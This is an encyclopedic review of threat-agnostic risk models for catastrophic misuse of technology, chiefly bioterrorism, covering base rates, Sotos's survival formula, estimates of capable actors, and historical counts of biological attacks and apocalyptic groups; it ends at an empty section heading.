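# Threat-agnostic models of catastrophic misuse of dangerous technologies

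## What a threat-agnostic model is and why it was proposed

A threat-agnostic model estimates how likely people are to cause a catastrophe with a dangerous technology in a given year, without specifying which pathogen, device or program they would use. Its inputs are how many people could build something capable of mass death, how many of them would want to, how often such efforts succeed, and how many people past attacks have killed. None of these inputs depends on the attacker's choice of weapon, whereas most risk models start from a particular weapon.

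The clearest statement of the approach is in *Request for Proposals* (Binder and Snyder-Beattie, 2022), a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to spend on preventing biological disasters and on which kinds of prevention. The decision depended on numbers it did not have, such as the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe and the shares of that risk that come from states, terrorists and accidents. *Request for Proposals* asked outside researchers to help estimate them. Binder and Snyder-Beattie both worked on the grantmaker's biosecurity team, and they credit the researcher Carl Shulman with first suggesting the method.

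### Threat assessment and base rates

The usual way to estimate such a risk is *threat assessment*, in which an analyst lists specific ways someone could cause a catastrophe, asks how hard each one is and who could manage it, and uses the answers to estimate the total risk. Frerichs, Salerno, Vogel and colleagues (2004) took this approach in *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. Half of the study is a history of who has used biological weapons, which shows that non-state groups had generally been more willing than states to use pathogens and toxins, and had concentrated on agents that were easy to obtain. The other half examines the technical hurdles to using such weapons. A threat-agnostic model could use much of the history unchanged, but Binder and Snyder-Beattie wanted to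 do without the technical analysis.

They proposed estimating risk from *base rates* instead. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year, or per opportunity. For example, if a country has had 20 coups in 100 years, the base rate is one every five years. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, here all coups in that country over that century. The examples in the request include the rate at which states and terrorist groups have sought biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and the rate at which laboratories in state weapons programs have leaked.

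Most of the judgment in estimating a base rate goes into choosing the reference class. *Silent Killers, Not Signals* (Rio and Cross, 2026), for example, reports more than 100 known cases since 1946 in which states planned or carried out an assassination with poison or a toxin. At least 16 states were involved. Over 80 years, that gives a base rate of a little more than one case a year. But 27 of the cases belong to apartheid South Africa, so up to a quarter of the rate comes from a single government that no longer exists, and a forecaster has to decide whether another like it is likely to arise. Almost all of the known operations came to light because something went wrong, often because the victim survived, so Rio and Cross think the true number is far higher. Using the list to estimate how often poisonings succeed would also give too low a figure, because successful ones are the hardest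 to detect.

A threat-agnostic model normally produces an *annual rate*, the expected number of events per year. A rate of 0.01 means one event per century on average. If events occur independently and at a steady rate λ, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). For λ = 0.01 this is 0.995%, so the rate and the probability are nearly the same number. They differ more for frequent events. At 1.25 poison plots a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 71%. The probability also grows over longer periods, so a rate of 0.01 sustained for 50 years gives a 39% chance of at least one event.

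An annual rate means little unless the size of the event is defined. In these models, a *catastrophe* kills at least about 100 million people, a little over 1% of the world's population. Extinction is a separate outcome that would be far harder for an attacker to cause. Vector's *Lone Wolf Bioterrorists and the Trajectory of Apocalyptic Narratives* (2017) makes the same distinction between global catastrophic risks, which are worldwide in reach but leave survivors, and existential risks, which would destroy humanity irreversibly.

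The choice of threshold can move an estimate by a factor of 100. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of roughly even odds that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 will occur within 25 years. That corresponds to an annual rate of about 2.8%. For a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival, Snyder-Beattie's own figure was 1% to 3%, and the summary by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gives the period as "our lifetimes". If a lifetime has 50 years left to run, this is 0.02% to 0.06% a year, which is between about 50 and 140 times lower. (Part of the gap has another cause: the first figure includes natural pandemics, which a model of misuse leaves out.)

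### Why leave the weapon out?

Binder and Snyder-Beattie give two reasons. The first is that threat assessment creates *information hazards*, which are harms that can follow from spreading true information. For example, an accurate survey of which bank vaults have faulty locks helps burglars, whatever its author intended. A good threat assessment finds the most feasible routes to a catastrophe, ranks them, and explains the obstacles to each. The better the analyst does this, the more useful the result is to an attacker. Binder and Snyder-Beattie say threat assessment may be valuable in certain situations, but they think "the harms outweigh the benefits in most cases".

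Keeping an assessment secret reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, because secrets leak. One project suggested in the request is to estimate how often state secrets about biological and nuclear weapons, including technical blueprints, leak. A table showing how many terrorist groups have sought such weapons would be of little use to an attacker even if it were published.

This reason has limits. Base rates can help a funder make broad choices, such as whether to fund laboratory safety, which prevents accidents, or the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which hinders terrorists. But screeners have to know which specific threats to look for. The same grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, now funds a good deal of work on specific threats, and its 2026 call for biosecurity projects asks for evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities and for the governance of particular high-risk technologies. The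 case against threat assessment is strongest when the aim is to estimate total risk, because the details then add danger and may not add much accuracy.

The second reason is that a list of threats leaves out whatever its author did not think of, so adding up the listed threats gives at best a lower bound on the total risk. Binder and Snyder-Beattie value the base-rate approach because it is relevant to scenarios "foreseen and unforeseen". They add that it helps in thinking about the misuse of other technologies, including AI and atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of making products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

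Mirror bacteria soon became an example from their own field. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin said the danger had come to people's attention only in the previous year, and Snyder-Beattie put the chance that their release would be catastrophic at more than 10%. A threat assessment from May 2022 would probably have left them out and so underestimated the total risk. An estimate of how many people want to cause mass death would not have needed revision, but an estimate of how many are *able* to cause it might have. A threat-agnostic model therefore protects against surprise better for some inputs than for others.

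Broad coverage also makes a model harder to support with evidence. *Going Viral*, an analysis of how COVID-19 changed the threat of biological terrorism, describes such terrorism as rare to date and likely to remain so. A handful of cases cannot support a precise rate, so the modeler has to widen the reference class to include chemical and nuclear plots, or all attacks that took long planning and technical skill. Each widening adds cases, but the added cases are less like the event in question. Past rates can also stop applying, for instance if the taboo on biological weapons collapsed and they became a normal part of military doctrine. Binder and Snyder-Beattie called such breaks "phase transitions" and wanted researchers to list them.

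### The four links in the chain

For a deliberate catastrophe to happen, somebody must be able to cause it, decide to try, and succeed, and the result must be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Most of the data that Binder and Snyder-Beattie asked for concerns one of these four conditions.

| Link | Question | Examples of data the request sought |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | How many people, groups or states could carry out every step? | Numbers of biologists with various skills, and their access to funds and equipment |
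| Intent | What share of them try in a given year? | The fraction of individuals who would commit very destructive acts if given the opportunity |
| Success | What share of attempts work? | The most impressive technical feats of terrorists and criminal gangs; how often governments infiltrate or destroy terrorist groups |
| Severity | How many people die when an attempt works? | The share of bioweapons spending that goes to contagious agents |

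Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, and the fourth gives the share of those that reach the threshold for a catastrophe. Some links are harder to measure than others. The number of trained biologists can be found in labor statistics, but no census records the tiny share of them who would kill millions of people. The request also covered accidents, which need a separate calculation because a laboratory leak requires no intent.

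Binder and Snyder-Beattie required proposals to help a researcher estimate the annual rate in two hypothetical scenarios, which state what a weapon would cost and how many experts it would take but not what it is. This requirement favored data collection. They hoped for databases of terrorist attacks, dangerous groups and biological accidents, for forecasts of wars, and for expert surveys, and they invited applicants from history undergraduates to research organizations. Detailed case studies, research into the ideological drivers of terrorism, and theoretical work whose parameters nobody could check against evidence were unlikely to qualify.

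### Few published results, and the cost of secrecy

The planned budget was $500,000 to $2 million. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,391,169 in grants to Arizona State University, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and several unnamed individuals. About half the money, $709,499, went to Arizona State for two projects led by Kathleen Vogel, one of the researchers behind the 2004 Sandia study. According to *Arizona State University — Projects to Estimate Biological Risk*, a record kept by Good Ventures, which funded the projects, one concerned the use of chemical and biological weapons by apocalyptic groups, and the other their use in assassinations. The first is close to the study of ideology that the request had discouraged, although the request did ask for data on cults and their commitments. The intent link may be hard to quantify without people who know such groups well.

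Few results are public. A reader of the copy of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked whether the findings would be published, and a commenter replied that there were plans to do so. Vogel's curriculum vitae lists a report on apocalyptic groups and biological weapons, written for Open Philanthropy and dated January 2025, but no copy appears to be public. The university's record of that project, Arizona Board of Regents' *Apocalyptic Millenarian Groups and Use of CBW Agents*, marks it as finished and lists no publications. More is available on assassinations. Vogel and Glenn Cross, who worked on both grants, published a book chapter in 2024, and Cross co-wrote the 2026 count of poison plots, though neither is clearly a product of the funding. Binder's influence is easier to trace. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk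 of Bioterrorism* (2025), a published method for turning tests of AI systems into risk estimates, lists Binder among the advisers in its acknowledgements.

The shortage of published work matters because openness should be one of the method's main advantages. If data about past attacks are published, anyone can recount the cases, dispute the reference class or rerun the arithmetic. Secret estimates of weapons risks have gone badly wrong before. Ahead of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials described mobile bioweapons laboratories that did not exist, based on intelligence that outsiders could not examine. Vogel's 2008 article "Iraqi Winnebagos of Death" discusses American bioweapons assessments.

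Even if a threat-agnostic model were fully published, outsiders would struggle to check one of its inputs, the probability that a weapon of a given cost and difficulty will become possible. Base rates can support an estimate of how often someone would use such a weapon if it existed, but estimating the actual risk also requires this probability. Judging it draws on the technical knowledge that the model was designed to keep out of print. If one expert thinks the probability is 5% and another thinks it is 50%, their estimates of the total risk will differ by a factor of ten. If neither can safely explain why, a reader has no good way to choose between them.

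## How the number of capable actors and their intent combine into a risk

The simplest threat-agnostic model uses two numbers: how many actors could cause a catastrophe, and how likely each is to do so in a given year. It came out of a debate about extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen a trace of other civilizations if the universe should contain many. The mathematician Joshua Cooper proposed an answer to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species reaching its space-faring age will almost immediately use the computers it builds rockets with to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

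In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, generalized Cooper's argument about pathogens. Neither of his model's two free parameters refers to biology, so the mathematics is the same for any technology.

### The survival formula

Let E be the number of capable actors and P the probability that any one of them ends civilization in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not do so is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of the E actors does so is (1 − P)^E. Civilization has to get through every year in turn, so its chance of lasting y years is

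S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which S(y) equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the median is about 0.693/(EP). The product EP is the annual rate. The mean survival time is 1/(EP), which is longer than the median because a few civilizations last a very long time.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) defines the collapse of civilization, or "ending civilization", as a profound loss of technological capacity, for example to a level at which interstellar communication is impossible. This is a higher threshold than 100 million deaths. The formula works for either threshold, but E and P must refer to the same one, and both will usually be larger for the lower threshold.

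P combines intent, success and severity in one number. The intent rate is the share of capable actors who try each year, and P equals this rate only if the weapon never fails.

Sotos estimated E by counting the scientists who had published at least five papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword, and found about 180,000. No comparable count exists for P, so modelers usually try several values. The table gives the resulting medians, first with E fixed at 180,000 and then with E growing by 2% a year.

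| P, per actor per year | Annual rate EP at the start | Median survival, E constant | Median survival, E growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 18% | 3.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years | 29 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.18% | 390 years | 110 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.018% | 3,900 years | 220 years |

Even if P is one in ten million, which would be remarkably low for a profession, the model gives civilization a median survival time of 39 years. The main lesson is that a tiny probability per person becomes a large risk when enough people have the means. Plausible values of P span at least three orders of magnitude, so the estimates in the table settle little without evidence about intent.

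### Does publishing papers make someone a capable actor?

The figure of 180,000 measures expertise, which may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Sotos concedes that an attacker might also need a great deal of money to hire staff and buy equipment, and so offers wealth as a second proxy. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion and about two dozen had at least $50 billion. With P at one in ten million, the value that gave 39 years above, counting only the billionaires gives a median of about 2,500 years, and counting only those with at least $10 billion gives about 30,000. Nobody has shown which proxy is more accurate, and the choice can change the median by a factor of several hundred.

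Another way to estimate E is to start with a broad population and remove the people who lack something essential. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports an estimate of this kind by Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American research institute. Sharkey began with roughly 100,000 faculty and doctoral students in American academic biology, then filtered for laboratory skill, access to equipment and the ability to work out a method independently. That left between 6,000 and 10,000 people, or 6% to 10%. If the same share applied to Sotos's 180,000 authors, E would be between 11,000 and 18,000, and the median would rise from 39 years to roughly 390 to 640 years. E may be even lower, because someone who could make a dangerous pathogen could not necessarily make one that would end civilization.

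In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) put the number of actors with access to a credible pandemic-class weapon lower still, at zero as far as anyone knew, and expected thousands to gain access in the near future. A year later, he wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to obtain the information needed to start a new pandemic single-handedly. On this view, the skilled people already exist and lack one piece of knowledge. A count of published authors would then measure how many people *could become* capable if that knowledge got out, and E would jump when it did.

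The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low a value for P among people who know how to collapse civilization. But if 180,000 people had that knowledge in 2015, the chance of civilization lasting the eleven years since then would have been only about 14%. Either P is lower than Sotos thinks or far fewer people are capable, and we can't tell which from the historical record because it constrains only the product EP. The record is also weak evidence against smaller values of P, since with 180,000 capable people the chance of surviving those eleven years was 82% if P is one in ten million and 99.8% if P is one in a billion.

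One can also estimate the product directly. In the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt put the chance that somebody would release a newly identified pandemic-capable virus at 0.5% to 3% a year. Sotos's author count gives an annual rate of 1.8% when P is one in ten million, which falls within that range. But the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Esvelt was estimating the chance of a release, and most releases would presumably fall well short of ending civilization. Esvelt also said the figure was hard to judge because only one known person in history would clearly have done it.

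### When the number of actors changes

The formula treats E as fixed, which suits a short forecast better than a long one. If E grows at a continuous rate g, the annual rate after t years is EP·e^(gt), and adding up that rate over time gives a new median of

ln(1 + gM) / g

where M is the median with no growth. At 2% a year, a median of 39 years falls to about 29, a loss of a quarter. But a median of 3,900 years falls to about 220, a loss of 94%. Growth does little harm when the risk is high, because the catastrophe usually arrives before E has changed much. When the risk is low, growth has centuries in which to work. (After 220 years at 2%, the number of capable actors would be about 14 million, so it matters whether anyone believes the growth could last that long.)

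In an unfinished draft from 2018, Shovelain and Turchin object mainly to Sotos's assumption that E, the number of dangerous actors, stays constant. They argue that this is unrealistic because a technological civilization either keeps developing or runs out of resources. As equipment gets cheaper, more people can afford it. In their example, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the number of actors grows exponentially. The cumulative probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4% after ten years to almost 99% after twenty. They call this kind of rapid transition a "dangerous decade".

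The paper's formula overstates how quickly the risk grows because it multiplies the elapsed time by the number of actors at the end of the period, as if all of them had been present from the beginning. Adding up the risk year by year gives a 36% chance of catastrophe after twenty years. The formula also doubles the number of actors about every 1.4 years, instead of the two years stated in the text. With both points corrected, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 29 years, rather than about 17.

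The draft's qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. With a two-year doubling time, the cumulative probability climbs from 10% to 90% in about nine years. The starting value of P also matters much less than in Sotos's model. Dividing P by ten multiplies the median time by ten when E is constant, but adds only about six and a half years when E doubles every two years. Anyone who expects growth that fast should therefore focus less on measuring P and more on whether the growth will continue. The draft bases its growth assumption on falling hardware prices, by analogy with computer chips, which is a poor guide if actors are limited by skill or a particular piece of knowledge.

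E can also fall without any change in people's intentions. An actor counts toward E only if the attack would end civilization, so a vaccine or an early-warning system that keeps an outbreak survivable lowers E. Sotos describes work against the most dangerous technologies as a way to reduce E, and social measures that make people less likely to use them as a way to reduce P. Sotos does not expect defense to keep up with attack in biology. Microbes spread faster than countermeasures can be developed, living things are harder to repair than to damage, and a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one.

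If defense did pull ahead, the yearly risk of catastrophe could fall over time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, applies the statistics of human lifespans to the survival of the species and finds that indefinite survival is possible if the yearly risk falls fast enough. Suppose the annual rate starts at 1.8%, as in the 39-year case, and falls by 2% a year. The yearly risks then add up to about 0.9 over all future time, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 41%. With a constant rate, however small, that chance is zero. The paper also finds that an early cut in an ongoing risk does more good than an equal cut made later.

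### Copycats, failures and second chances

Multiplying the survival probabilities assumes that each actor decides independently of the others. Evidence from other kinds of violence casts some doubt on this. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a contagion model to American data and found that each mass killing with firearms incited at least 0.30 new ones, with the effect lasting about 13 days on average. If copycat attacks inspire further attacks at the same rate, 100 original attacks lead to about 143 in total.

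Later research has not consistently supported that finding. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on how media exposure shapes violence, reports that Lankford and Tomek found no clustering beyond chance when they used a different definition and model. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increase news coverage but coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. The paper also notes that these studies measure different things. An offender can copy an earlier one even if the overall rate of attacks does not rise.

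Contagion would affect Sotos's model less than one might expect, because if the first attack ends civilization, nobody is left to copy it. Imitation matters only when attacks fail or do limited damage. Counting copied attacks can even make the standard formula too pessimistic. Suppose an analyst takes the annual rate from a historical list of attacks, 30% of which were copies. Only the other 70% started a new cluster, and survival depends on when the first cluster begins. If every attack were fatal, the median survival time would be about 55 years, compared with the formula's 39. Shared causes, such as a war, a new ideology or the publication of a dangerous method, are more worrying because they can raise P for thousands of people at once.

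Real weapons often fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the annual rate of catastrophes falls by a factor of ten and the 39-year median becomes about 390 years. On average, nine failures would precede the first success, and Sotos's formula does not account for anyone learning from them. Suppose that actors make attempts at a rate of 1.8% a year, and that after each failure governments tighten controls enough to cut the rate of further attempts by a fifth. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the seventh attempt. The average wait for that attempt is about 390 years without learning and about 840 years with it. The one-fifth cut is an invented figure, and failures could instead increase the risk, since later attackers can learn from them what to avoid.

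Shovelain and Turchin write that a smaller catastrophe could halt technological progress before a larger one became possible, which would make the risk partly self-limiting. They add that this limit could fail if the number of actors grew very quickly, because many smaller catastrophes might then happen at the same time and amount to a global one.

Sotos's model also stops at the first collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) instead simulates civilizations that can collapse and recover, using ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years. Depending on the future, civilization was technologically active for between about 38% and 100% of its lifespan. A median of 39 years until the first collapse is therefore not the total time a civilization spends with advanced technology, and it doesn't show whether the survivors could rebuild.

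### Differences between actors and uncertainty about all of them

The 180,000 scientists almost certainly don't all have the same P. Sotos claimed that spreading the individual probabilities around their mean always lowers civilization's chance of survival. This is correct for differences *between* actors, because the chance of surviving a year is the product (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)... over all actors, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal.

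The distribution of the total probability among actors almost always has a negligible effect, however. An appendix to Sotos's later 2021 essay uses the approximation ln(1 − P) ≈ −P to show that only the sum of the probabilities matters as long as no actor's P is above about 0.1. Someone with three times the normal P counts as three normal actors. The essay uses this rule to treat a hypothetical superintelligent machine as an addition to the number of human actors. Even if one person held the entire 1.8% annual rate that had been shared among 180,000 people, median survival would fall only from 38.5 years to 38.2, or by about four months.

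This result means that a modeler needs only the average P, not the whole distribution. It also means that a few unusually dangerous people can account for most of the risk. In Sotos's example, 2,755 billionaires with a P of one in a million give a median of 251 years. If one of them had a P of 15%, the median would be 4.2 years. The median drops this much because that one person raises the sum of the P values, which the earlier example kept fixed.

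Sotos also concludes that, because risks from different technologies add together, the technology with the most capable actors dominates the total. By the same rule, this follows only if P is the same for every technology. Sotos counts just two people who could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe. If each had a 0.9% chance of doing so in a given year, they would contribute as much risk as 180,000 biologists, each with a P of one in ten million.

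Uncertainty about a P that is *common* to all the actors works in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the annual rate is 0.02. The chance of surviving 50 years is then e^(−1), or 37%. A second forecaster thinks there are even odds that the rate is 0.002 or 0.038, which also average 0.02. The chance of surviving 50 years is 90% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher rate, so the second forecaster's overall chance is their average, about 53%.

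The two forecasters give almost the same chance of catastrophe next year, about 2%. Their forecasts diverge over longer periods because civilization can end only once. At a high annual rate, catastrophe will probably have happened within a few decades, so later years add little to the total risk, whereas at a low rate civilization is likely to last for centuries. Survival is also evidence that the rate is low. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the second forecaster should put the chance of being in the safer world at 86% and expect an annual rate of about 0.7%. The first forecaster, who was certain of the rate, would still say 2%.

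The same mathematics applies to any gain that an unknown, constant hazard might wipe out. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou on how people and animals should value future rewards they might lose before collecting them. If the possible hazard rates have a suitable distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. With k = 0.02 per year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 50%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 0.02. The chance of surviving 500 years is about 9%, compared with 0.005%.

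If a forecaster gives each of the four values of P in the table above a probability of one quarter and keeps E at 180,000, the mean annual rate is 5%. Putting that mean into Sotos's formula gives an 8% chance of surviving 50 years. Averaging the four survival probabilities, which is the correct calculation, gives 58%. Even so, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 4.6%, almost all of it from the most pessimistic of the four values. A forecaster who used only a middle value of P, about one in 30 million, would put the first-year chance at 0.6%.

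The distinction also weakens the model as an answer to Fermi's question. Under the survival formula, half of all civilizations are gone after one median lifetime, three quarters after two, and all but about one in 10^24 after 80. Sotos considers this severe enough to be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents nearly all matter in the universe from giving rise to civilizations that colonize space. The one-in-10^24 figure holds only if every civilization has roughly the same EP forever. If one in a thousand made its risk negligible, about one in a thousand would survive, roughly 10^21 times as many as the formula predicts.

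*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes a related objection to all theories of this type: even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, that would do little to explain why the universe appears empty. The paper instead argues that scientists are so uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise that humanity could quite easily be alone in the observable universe. If so, the absence of visible aliens is no reason to think that EP is high, and EP has to be estimated from evidence about people.

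## Estimating how many actors would want to cause a catastrophe

A modeler can calculate an intent rate from history by adding up the years in which each actor could have made an attempt, then dividing the number of attempts by that total. If 1,000 people each had a usable weapon for ten years and one of them tried to kill millions with it, the intent rate would be one in 10,000 per person per year.

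For biological weapons, modelers can't get either number directly from history. No known terrorist group has had a weapon that could kill 100 million people, so the total number of years in which groups have had one is zero or close to it. Modelers therefore start with people who tried to use much weaker weapons, and estimate how many of them would have wanted to cause a catastrophe.

### Counting past attempts

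*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its incident counts from a 2015 risk assessment by Gryphon Scientific, which lists 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each per year. A biocrime has a private motive, such as revenge or money, while bioterrorism serves a political, religious or other ideological cause. Many of the entries are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States.

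Other researchers have defined "bioterrorism" in different ways. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a University of Maryland database that includes plots and threats by anyone with an ideological motive. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) uses a similar database from the Monterey Institute of International Studies, which also includes hoaxes. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, reports only terrorist attacks. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a study for the US National Defense University that was still being expanded in 2001, separates terrorists who used or tried to use a biological agent from those who only threatened to or showed an interest. The strictest count, in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*,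 excludes agents of little concern and includes only two perpetrators.

| Count | Period | Cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues: plots, threats and attacks | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| Tucker: terrorist events, including hoaxes | 1960–1999 | 55 | 1.4 |
| Gryphon Scientific: bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| *From pandemics to preparedness*: terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
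| Carus: confirmed use or attempted use by terrorists | 1900–2000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*: perpetrators using highly dangerous agents | 1975–2016 | 2 | 0.05 |

The highest rate is about 80 times the lowest. The low figures are more relevant to a model of catastrophe, since someone who mails harmless powder may only want to frighten people. Even the low figures include people with no interest in mass death. Of the five groups that Carus confirmed as users or attempted users, one poisoned cattle in colonial Kenya, one dumped contaminated soil as a protest, and one was a wartime resistance movement attacking German forces. The fourth, the Rajneeshee cult, gave 751 people food poisoning in Oregon in 1984 to keep them from voting in a local election. Only the fifth, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to kill large numbers of people.

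The start date affects the estimated rate almost as much as the definition does. Carus confirmed 27 terrorist cases of any kind in the twentieth century, 19 of them in the 1990s. A forecaster would get a rate of 1.9 a year from the 1990s alone and 0.09 a year from the 90 years before. Part of this twentyfold difference may come from better records. When Carus first looked, only three of the 12 terrorist cases then known dated from the 1990s, and further searching produced the apparent surge.

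Publicity can also multiply the number of incidents without changing the number of people who want to commit mass murder. Tucker traces a wave of American anthrax hoaxes in 1998 to news coverage of the arrest of Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist links whose anthrax turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

### State programs and state use

States have used biological weapons more often than terrorists have, and with worse results. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Dividing 18 by 85 years gives about a 20% chance of a case each year. They lower this to about 10% because most of the cases came before the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the countries responsible no longer have programs, and many of the cases happened during wars between great powers, which are rare.

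The direction of the adjustment is easy to defend, but its size is a matter of judgment, since the same three reasons could support a cut to 5% or 2%. Slides from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), an American defense research center, describe known state use since 1945 as "very limited". An average over the whole period also combines very different rates in peace and war. If most use happens in world wars, the chance for next year depends mainly on whether such a war is under way.

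A rate per program-year is closer to an intent rate than a rate per calendar year, because it counts only the states that had the means. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give start and end dates for offensive programs in 11 countries, from Germany's three years during the First World War to about seven decades in the Soviet Union. These total roughly 280 program-years, so eighteen uses is one for every 15 or so, or about 6% per program per year. A longer list of programs would lower the figure, and as many as 23 states have had a program if probable and possible cases are counted.

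This is a rate of *use*, and none of the 18 cases came close to 100 million deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state program had directly tried to develop a weapon that threatened human survival, although they think deterrence could give a state a reason to. Applying the rate to the present also requires the number of current programs, which is uncertain. According to the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, no public reporting shows that any country maintains a large program, but the United States cannot confirm that all the past ones have ended.

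### Groups that wanted to kill most of humanity

Very few groups have said they wanted to kill most or all of the world's people. Two college students, Steven Pera and Allan Schwander, formed the American group R.I.S.E. around 1972. They hoped to protect nature by killing most of humanity and starting the species again with a chosen few. According to Tucker, they later narrowed the target from the entire world to the residents of five states around Chicago. They abandoned the plan when others discovered their cultures, and the two founders fled to Cuba.

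Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and scientific training. It is best known for releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had already tried and failed to carry out biological attacks, ten times by Tucker's count. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which reviews research on the cult's biological program, calls the case a key data point for assessing bioterrorism because there are so few others.

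Writers disagree about what Aum wanted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie state that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. Carus describes the killing as part of an effort to seize control of Japan. Tucker lists several aims, including fulfilling a prophecy, eliminating rivals and stopping an unfavorable court ruling. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes the goal as setting off an apocalyptic war from which the cult's leader would emerge as a new Christ. A group that plans to govern the survivors does not want extinction, though it may be willing to see 100 million people die.

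The Gaia Liberation Front went further in writing than either group. Its manifesto calls humankind an alien species and argues for wiping it out with engineered viruses. But the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* describes the Front as "amorphous", and neither Millett and Snyder-Beattie nor Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it tried to do so. The manifesto is evidence that somebody found extinction attractive enough to write about, which is much weaker than evidence of intent to act.

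The number of attempts depends on how many people a group must have intended to kill. Since 1945, at most one known group has tried to kill every human being, and none has if Carus is right about Aum. One or two have tried to kill at least a large part of humanity. Two groups in 80 years is a worldwide rate of 2.5% a year. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 9%. Undetected plots would raise the figure. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told the US Senate in 1997 that the bureau had dealt with threats that advocated destroying the world, though a threat need not have a serious plan behind it.

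Kallenborn and Ackerman ask what could lead anyone to want to end the world. They argue that among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly do, because of severe depression, delusions or some private system of belief. This worries them less than it might because an attack on that scale is much harder for one person than for several people working together. But the members of a group would generally all have to share the goal. Few of the usual reasons for joining a violent group, such as family ties or thrill-seeking, would lead someone to accept the end of humanity, which leaves ideology as the motive they could share.

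Kallenborn and Ackerman identify a few ideologies that might motivate someone to destroy humanity. Some religious groups and cults believe a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, although most are content to wait for God or outside forces to do it. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. Strong negative utilitarians believe that reducing suffering matters above all else. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view could favor a "benevolent world-exploder" who ends all suffering by ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. They consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity in the near to medium term, but they base this judgment on terrorists' limited capabilities as well as on how rare the motive is.

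### Estimating a rate from zero events

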